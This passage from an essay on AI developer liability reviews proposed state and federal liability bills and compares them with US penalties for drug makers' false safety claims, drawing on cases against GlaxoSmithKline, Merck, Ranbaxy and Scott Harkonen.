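Illinois's SB 3444 would instead have shielded developers of models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published its safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. The company said this kind of approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, and it warned against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill.

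One argument for such a shield is that a single verdict could destroy a company that had been honest about its risks. Another is that it would reward developers for publishing safety information. But the bill's threshold was odd, because a developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of damage would have had to pay for all of it, while one whose carelessness caused $1.1 billion could have owed nothing. The shield would also have covered the largest accidents, for which developers already have too little to lose.

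SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, the transparency law that resembles California's.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a narrower liability shield, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It covers AI used by professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* (2025), these professionals would remain liable for their mistakes, but the developer would be protected if it publicly disclosed how its system works. The protection would not extend to self-driving vehicles, or to developers that were reckless or engaged in misconduct.

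The reasoning is that a trained professional who understands a tool's limits is best placed to catch its errors. This works when a careful doctor would notice the error. If a model misreads a scan in a way no careful doctor would have spotted, the doctor has not been negligent and the developer is immune, so the injured patient receives nothing from either. The bill has not advanced since its introduction, and Lummis did not seek re-election in 2026.

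| Bill | Effect on an injured third party | Main condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Easier to sue developers over harm by their agents | – | Discussion draft |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers liable for models' unintended actions | The action harmed a third party | Not yet introduced |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No claim against the developer for the largest harms | Published safety documents; no intent or recklessness | Apparently not enacted |
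| RISE Act | No claim against the developer for errors in professionals' work | Public disclosure; no recklessness or misconduct | Stalled in the Senate |

Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump has resisted new rules that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a liability bill, its supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

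## How drug makers are punished for false safety claims

Drug makers already face most of the penalties that lawmakers are now considering for AI developers. A company that makes a single false claim may have to pay a criminal fine, compensate patients and repay the government, and its managers can go to prison.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned "misbranded" medicines, but in *United States v. Johnson* (1911) the Supreme Court held that the ban covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients but not a false claim that it cured cancer. Congress extended the ban to false claims about cures the next year, but prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine for infections that it had dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law had not required the company to test the medicine. Officials could seize the bottles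 only because the word "elixir" on the label wrongly implied that they contained alcohol. Congress responded by passing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which is still in force.

### Approval and the label

Under the 1938 act, a company can't sell a new drug until it has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug is safe. Since 1962 it has also had to show that the drug works. The company usually tests the drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, and then on a much larger group, some of whom receive a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA staff receive each patient's results and can redo the company's calculations.

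The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, along with its label, a document for doctors that lists those uses, the doses and the known risks. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company may promote it only for the approved ones, as the Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2012) explains. Prosecutors can therefore compare the company's later claims with the label instead of asking a jury to work out from scratch how safe the drug is.

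Once the drug is on sale, the company has 15 days to report any serious side effect that the label doesn't mention, usually even if it doubts that the drug was the cause. It must also send the FDA periodic reports that include new studies. California gives frontier developers the same 15 days to report, but only for the few kinds of incident listed in SB 53.

### Misbranding

A drug is misbranded if its labelling, including brochures and similar material, is false or misleading in any respect. It is also misbranded if the label lacks adequate directions for a use the company promotes, and this is how promoting an unapproved use becomes a crime.

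Selling a misbranded drug across state lines is a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison, even if nobody at the company knew anything was wrong. The offence becomes a felony, with up to three years, if the defendant meant to defraud or mislead, or already has a conviction under the act. Failing to send the FDA a required report is a separate offence with the same two levels. The fines in the act are small, but the general federal maximum of twice the gain applies too, so even a misdemeanour can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars.

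Pfizer's Bextra case is an example of the felony. According to ProPublica's *Big Pharma's Big Fines*, the company promoted the painkiller for acute pain at doses the FDA had considered dangerously high, and the 2009 guilty plea included an admission of "intent to defraud or mislead".

Free speech protections limit these prosecutions. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a salesman who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses, because the government had prosecuted him for what he said without having to show that it was false. Since then, prosecutors have had more reason to focus on claims they can prove are false or misleading.

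### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought medicines from manufacturers and resold them under its own name. Some of the medicines were misbranded or below strength. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by 5 votes to 4, although nobody had proved that he knew about the faulty shipments. The majority thought it fairer to put the risk on people who could at least find out about a danger than on customers who could not.

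The second case was *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, and FDA inspectors twice found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by 6 votes to 3, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so.

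A manager can defend himself by producing evidence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he could have prevented it. Trusting a subordinate isn't a sufficient defense, particularly after a warning. Park, for example, had known for more than a year that another Acme warehouse had the same problem.

Courts have rarely sent anyone to prison under the doctrine. In 2007 three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty as responsible officers after the company admitted misleading doctors about the risk of addiction. Together they paid $34.5 million, and they received probation. In 2011 four managers at Synthes, a medical device company, were sentenced to between five and nine months in prison. The company had tested a bone cement on spinal patients without approval, and three of the patients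 had died. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, were sentenced to three months each over a salmonella outbreak, and an appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016. In the Synthes and DeCoster cases, the judges thought the defendants had done worse than fail to notice a violation. Such prosecutions may become rarer, because an order President Trump signed in May 2025 generally discourages prosecuting regulatory crimes that don't require a guilty mental state.

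If the doctrine applied to AI, prosecutors could charge the chief executive in the hypothetical case without evidence that he knew about the missing test. They would only have to show that he had the authority to ensure the test was done. That would solve the problem of divided knowledge that helped defeat the Boeing prosecution. But a chief executive might be convicted even if his head of testing had skilfully deceived him, and his best defence would be to show that even careful checks would have missed the lie.

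### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union army. It applies to anyone who knowingly presents a false bill to the federal government or causes someone else to present one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. A drug maker rarely bills the government directly. But if its false statements about a drug lead doctors to prescribe it for a use that public health programmes don't cover, and pharmacies then bill those programmes, the company may have caused each of those bills.

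The defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Suppose Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, pays for 10,000 such prescriptions at $100 each. The loss is $1 million, so triple damages are $3 million. The penalty is at least $14,000 per claim, which adds at least $140 million. A court might find that sum excessive under the Constitution, but most companies settle rather than test this in court.

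The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the complaint in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. Dinesh Thakur, a former executive of the generic drug maker Ranbaxy, was due about $48.6 million, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million*. SB 53 protects an engineer from retaliation for reporting a skipped safety test but doesn't offer a reward. Even if it offered a quarter of a $1 million fine, $250,000 would be poor compensation for losing a career.

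### Exclusion from federal health programmes

The health department can exclude a company or person from federal programmes, which then do not pay for anything the excluded party makes, prescribes or supplies. Exclusion is compulsory for at least five years after a felony conviction involving health care fraud. It is usually optional after a misdemeanour, so a drug maker has a strong reason to plead guilty to one and pay a large fine.

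Government programmes pay for more than 40% of the prescription drugs that Americans buy from pharmacies, so exclusion from these programmes could do more damage to a company than any fine. Officials are reluctant to exclude a company because that would also cut off patients who depend on its other products, and the companies know this. The consumer group Public Citizen, which tracked settlements from 1991 to 2017, knew of no parent drug company that had ever been excluded. In the Bextra case, a Pfizer subsidiary pleaded guilty, which kept Pfizer itself in the programmes.

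The department usually agrees not to exclude a company that signs a corporate integrity agreement, which sets out how the company will run its business under outside review for about five years. Pfizer signed its fourth in 2009, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. Either the earlier agreements had not changed the company much, or its sales force had found new ways to break the rules.

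### Four cases

| Defendant | False or missing information | Criminal outcome | Money | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlaxoSmithKline (2012) | Left safety data on a diabetes drug out of reports to the FDA | Three misdemeanours, one of them for the missing data | $1 billion criminal, $2 billion civil | One lawyer tried and acquitted |
| Merck (2011) | Unsupported claims about a painkiller's effect on the heart | One misdemeanour, for promoting an unapproved use | $322 million criminal, $628 million civil, $4.85 billion to patients | None charged |
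| Ranbaxy (2013) | False dates for quality tests | Seven felonies | $150 million criminal, $350 million civil | None charged, but the former owners lost a private claim |
| Scott Harkonen (2009) | Press release that presented a failed trial as a success | Wire fraud | $20,000 fine, later $5.9 million in legal costs | Home confinement, then a pardon |

Between 2001 and 2007, GlaxoSmithKline left some data about its diabetes drug Avandia out of its reports to the FDA, including two studies done in response to European regulators' concerns about heart risks. The company also promoted the antidepressant Paxil for children, a use the FDA had never approved, and helped to publish an article that misreported a failed trial in young patients as a success. The Department of Justice attributed $242.6 million of the company's criminal payment, about a quarter, to the missing Avandia data. All three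 criminal charges were misdemeanours (Rx Compliance Report, *GSK's $3 Billion Settlement Reflects Continued Expansion In Scope Of Pharma Plea*, 2012).

The company's integrity agreement let it take back bonuses from current and former executives if they or their subordinates engaged in significant misconduct. The agreement also required the company to stop basing its sales staff's pay on sales in their territories. Prosecutors tried only one individual, company lawyer Lauren Stevens, for allegedly obstructing an FDA inquiry into another drug. In 2011 the judge acquitted her without sending the case to the jury.

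The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial found no clear increase in heart attacks. The company was still guilty of withholding data, because the FDA needed that data to find out whether the drug was dangerous. The same reasoning would justify punishing an AI developer that withheld an alarming test result, even if its model later proved harmless.

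Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug after evidence that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nearly $1 Billion Civil and Criminal Resolution with Merck* (2011), the company pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use in April 2002, a crime unrelated to those risks. A civil settlement resolved allegations that its representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's effects on the heart. Prosecutors can prove an approval date with a single document, but a trial over what Merck knew about heart attacks would have needed weeks of expert testimony.

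Merck paid about five times as much to settle patients' lawsuits over Vioxx as it paid the government. It had won most of the cases that reached a jury, but in 2007 it agreed to settle about 50,000 lawsuits for $4.85 billion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Merck will pay $950M to settle Vioxx investigation*. That is an average of $97,000 per lawsuit before lawyers' fees.

The **Ranbaxy** case is the closest to the hypothetical developer's false report. Drug makers store samples and test them at set intervals to check that the medicine doesn't deteriorate. Ranbaxy gave the FDA false dates for some of these tests. It had run them weeks or months late, and had run some within days of each other that should have been months apart. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to three felonies under the drug law and four counts of knowingly making false statements to the FDA, according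 to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

American prosecutors charged none of the people who had written or approved the reports. The company's buyer, which had billions at stake, pursued individuals more determinedly. The Singh family had sold its controlling stake to Daiichi Sankyo, a Japanese drug maker, in 2008, and in 2016 a tribunal in Singapore ordered the sellers to pay roughly $500 million, including interest, for concealing the American investigation.

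Scott Harkonen was chief executive of InterMune, a California company that tested its drug Actimmune on patients with a fatal scarring of the lungs. The trial missed its main goal and all ten secondary ones. Harkonen then had the data reanalysed, and a witness remembered him wanting to "cut that data and slice it" until he got the right result. In an August 2002 press release, the company announced that Actimmune reduced deaths by 70% in patients with mild to moderate disease and predicted peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year. A larger trial stopped early in 2007 because the drug was not prolonging lives.

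In 2009 a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud and acquitted him of misbranding. He spent nine years trying to overturn the conviction, partly by arguing that the press release expressed a scientific opinion. The courts replied that he could analyse the data as he liked, but that his crime was misrepresenting what the clinical trial had found. Cook (2023) recounts their reasoning in *InterMune, Inc., and Roche Holdings, Inc. v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D*, a Delaware court ruling about his legal bills. The trial judge thought the case would have been very different if the press release had set out other evidence for believing in the drug.

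Prosecutors wanted ten years in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation, with six months of home confinement, 200 hours of community service and the fine. The health department excluded Harkonen from federal programmes for five years (BioCentury, *HHS OIG bans Harkonen from federal programs*, 2011). President Trump pardoned him on 19 January 2021 (Department of Justice, *Pardons Granted by President Donald J. Trump (2017-2021)*). But the pardon did not erase the conviction, and in 2024 the Delaware court ordered him to repay InterMune $5.9 million that it had paid to settle with insurers over his defence costs (Cook (2024), in *InterMune, Inc. and Roche Holdings, Inc. v. W. Scott Harkonen, M.D*).

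Harkonen's conviction matters for AI because he made his false claim to the public rather than to a regulator. If a developer announced a false test result in a press release meant to sell its new model, prosecutors could use the same theory.

### Fines as a cost of business

Critics say that large drug makers treat penalties as an ordinary expense. The best-known evidence is a short study in *JAMA* by Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020), who added up the penalties that 26 large drug companies paid in the United States for illegal activities between 2003 and 2016. Twenty-two of the companies paid penalties, which totaled about $33 billion. Eleven companies accounted for 88% of that total.

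The penalties look small relative to revenue and profits. They reached 1% of revenue at only a few companies, including Schering-Plough, GlaxoSmithKline, Allergan and Wyeth, according to The Medical Republic's *Most big pharma firms broke law in last decade*. Public Citizen calculated that the whole industry's $38.6 billion in penalties over 27 years equaled about 5% of the $711 billion in profits that the 11 largest companies made in ten of those years. The penalties cover more companies and more years than the profits, so the true share must be lower.

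Even so, 1% of revenue over 14 years is more than a company would pay if it were fined the EU AI Act's maximum once in that time. That maximum is 3% of one year's revenue, or about 0.2% of revenue over the 14 years if sales were steady.

Deterrence depends on the gain from the particular violation, so total revenue is also the wrong comparison. The data firm IMS Health put sales of Avandia, Paxil and Wellbutrin, the three drugs in GlaxoSmithKline's guilty plea, at about $28 billion over the relevant years. If a tenth of those sales came from unlawful promotion, the $3 billion settlement slightly exceeded them, but if a third did, the company made billions of dollars more than it paid. Nobody outside the company knows the proportion, and the settlement also covered other drugs.

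Merck paid far more in relation to its sales. Vioxx sales exceeded $11 billion, according to ProgramBusiness' *Merck agrees to pay $950 million settlement in Vioxx charge*, and Merck paid roughly half that, about $5.8 billion, to patients and the authorities. A company is unlikely to treat that as a routine expense. But private lawsuits accounted for most of the money, and the authorities' share was less than 9% of sales.

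Delay further reduces the real cost of the fines. GlaxoSmithKline stopped promoting Paxil and Wellbutrin unlawfully in 2003 and paid $757 million for those crimes in 2012. For a company that could earn 8% a year on its money, a fine paid after nine years costs half as much as one paid immediately. The managers who benefited from the crimes may also have left the company by then.

Repeated settlements are perhaps better evidence that the penalties were too low. Public Citizen counted 14 federal settlements for Pfizer and nine each for GlaxoSmithKline and Novartis. A company that sells hundreds of products for 27 years will probably break some rules, but four of the 26 companies in the *JAMA* study had no penalties. Arnold attributed the difference to companies' leaders, and complained that the worst offenders spent shareholders' money "typically without executive liability". However, some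 of the companies without penalties may have avoided detection. On the whole, the evidence supports the critics on government fines alone, but not on the total a company can lose when its drug injures people.

### Patients' lawsuits and preemption

Because the FDA approves a drug's label, a manufacturer can argue that federal law preempts a patient's state-law claim over what the label says.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected, by 6 votes to 3, a drug maker's argument that it could not satisfy both the FDA and a Vermont jury. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, had lost her forearm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. The label warned of gangrene but didn't forbid that method. The Court reasoned that FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth would have had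 a defence only with clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change.

Makers of generic drugs can't change a label on their own, because the law requires them to copy the brand-name one. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court therefore held 5–4 that patients can't sue generic makers for inadequate warnings. Two years later, in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett*, the Court threw out a $21 million award to a woman who had lost most of her skin and much of her sight after taking a generic painkiller. She had argued that the drug's design was defective, but the manufacturer couldn't change the design either. About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generics, so most patients have weaker rights than Levine did, even when the pills are chemically identical.

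Under these rulings, a company stays liable for the warnings it has the power to change. Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and model reports, so they would not be protected from lawsuits under this principle. A licensing law could change that. When the FDA approves a high-risk medical device, a clause in the statute expressly blocks most lawsuits over the device's safety, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The drug law has no such clause. If Congress requires government approval of AI models, it should state in the law whether approval blocks these lawsuits, because courts took decades to settle this for drugs.

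Patients' lawyers have sometimes found safety evidence that regulators missed. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), who had advised claimants' lawyers, studied internal documents that Merck had disclosed in the Vioxx litigation. In April 2001, Merck's analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems had shown about three times as many deaths among those taking Vioxx as among those on a placebo. The company did not promptly give that analysis to the FDA. Merck disputed Psaty and Kronmal's account of its conduct.

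A state lawsuit similarly led to scrutiny of Avandia's safety. New York sued GlaxoSmithKline in 2004 for concealing studies of Paxil in children, and the company settled by agreeing to publish its trial results online. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski used that website to combine 42 trials of Avandia, many of them unpublished, and reported a 43% increase in heart attacks. The later re-examination cast doubt on the figure, but outsiders could not have investigated the risk without the website.

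But lawsuits are an unreliable way to inform the public. The parties often settle before trial and keep the documents secret, and the most revealing ones may reach regulators years after the drug has harmed patients.

### What frontier AI lacks

Companies have a reason to answer the FDA's questions because it can keep their drugs off the market. After inspecting Ranbaxy's factories, the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs in 2008, five years before the company pleaded guilty. No American agency has that power over AI models, so a developer that publishes a false report has usually lied only to the public, which is harder to prosecute than lying to an agency.

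Copying the FDA's process would be expensive. Its standard target for reviewing a new drug is ten months, on top of years of trials. At $9.5 million a day, a ten-month wait would cost the hypothetical developer about $2.9 billion in sales. Developers also change their models every few months, while a drug remains the same molecule after approval. The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, but people use a general-purpose model for everything from homework to chemistry, so it is not obvious what its label would list or what would count as promoting an unapproved use.

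Drug regulation also depends on an agreed way to measure safety. Before a trial begins, the company writes down what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Prosecutors could show that Harkonen's press release was misleading because InterMune had named its goals in advance and missed all of them. AI developers mostly choose their own tests and can replace them between models, so a developer that searched its results for a flattering figure would often not have missed any target set in advance.

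The statistics of drug trials don't apply well to AI models either. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. If a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, its developer can draw the same conclusion only about similar requests, and criminals will look for different ones. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 failures in 100,000 attempts, and for some kinds of weapon one failure may be too many. Researchers also can't count AI catastrophes the way they counted heart attacks, because none has happened yet.

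Finally, the government buys far more medicine than AI. Civil claims, mostly over what public programmes paid for drugs, produced about two-thirds of the money the authorities collected from GlaxoSmithKline and Merck, and 70% of what they collected from Ranbaxy. The whistleblowers' rewards also came from these claims. A frontier developer earns most of its revenue from companies and consumers, and the False Claims Act doesn't cover lies told to them.

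The act does cover developers' contracts with the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded several developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer won a $200 million contract by lying about a safety test, and a court treated the whole price as the government's loss, the developer would owe triple damages of $600 million, 300 times the likely maximum under SB 53. An engineer who exposed the lie could receive at least $90 million of that. Triple damages would not deter lying when the contract price is tiny, as it was in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1.
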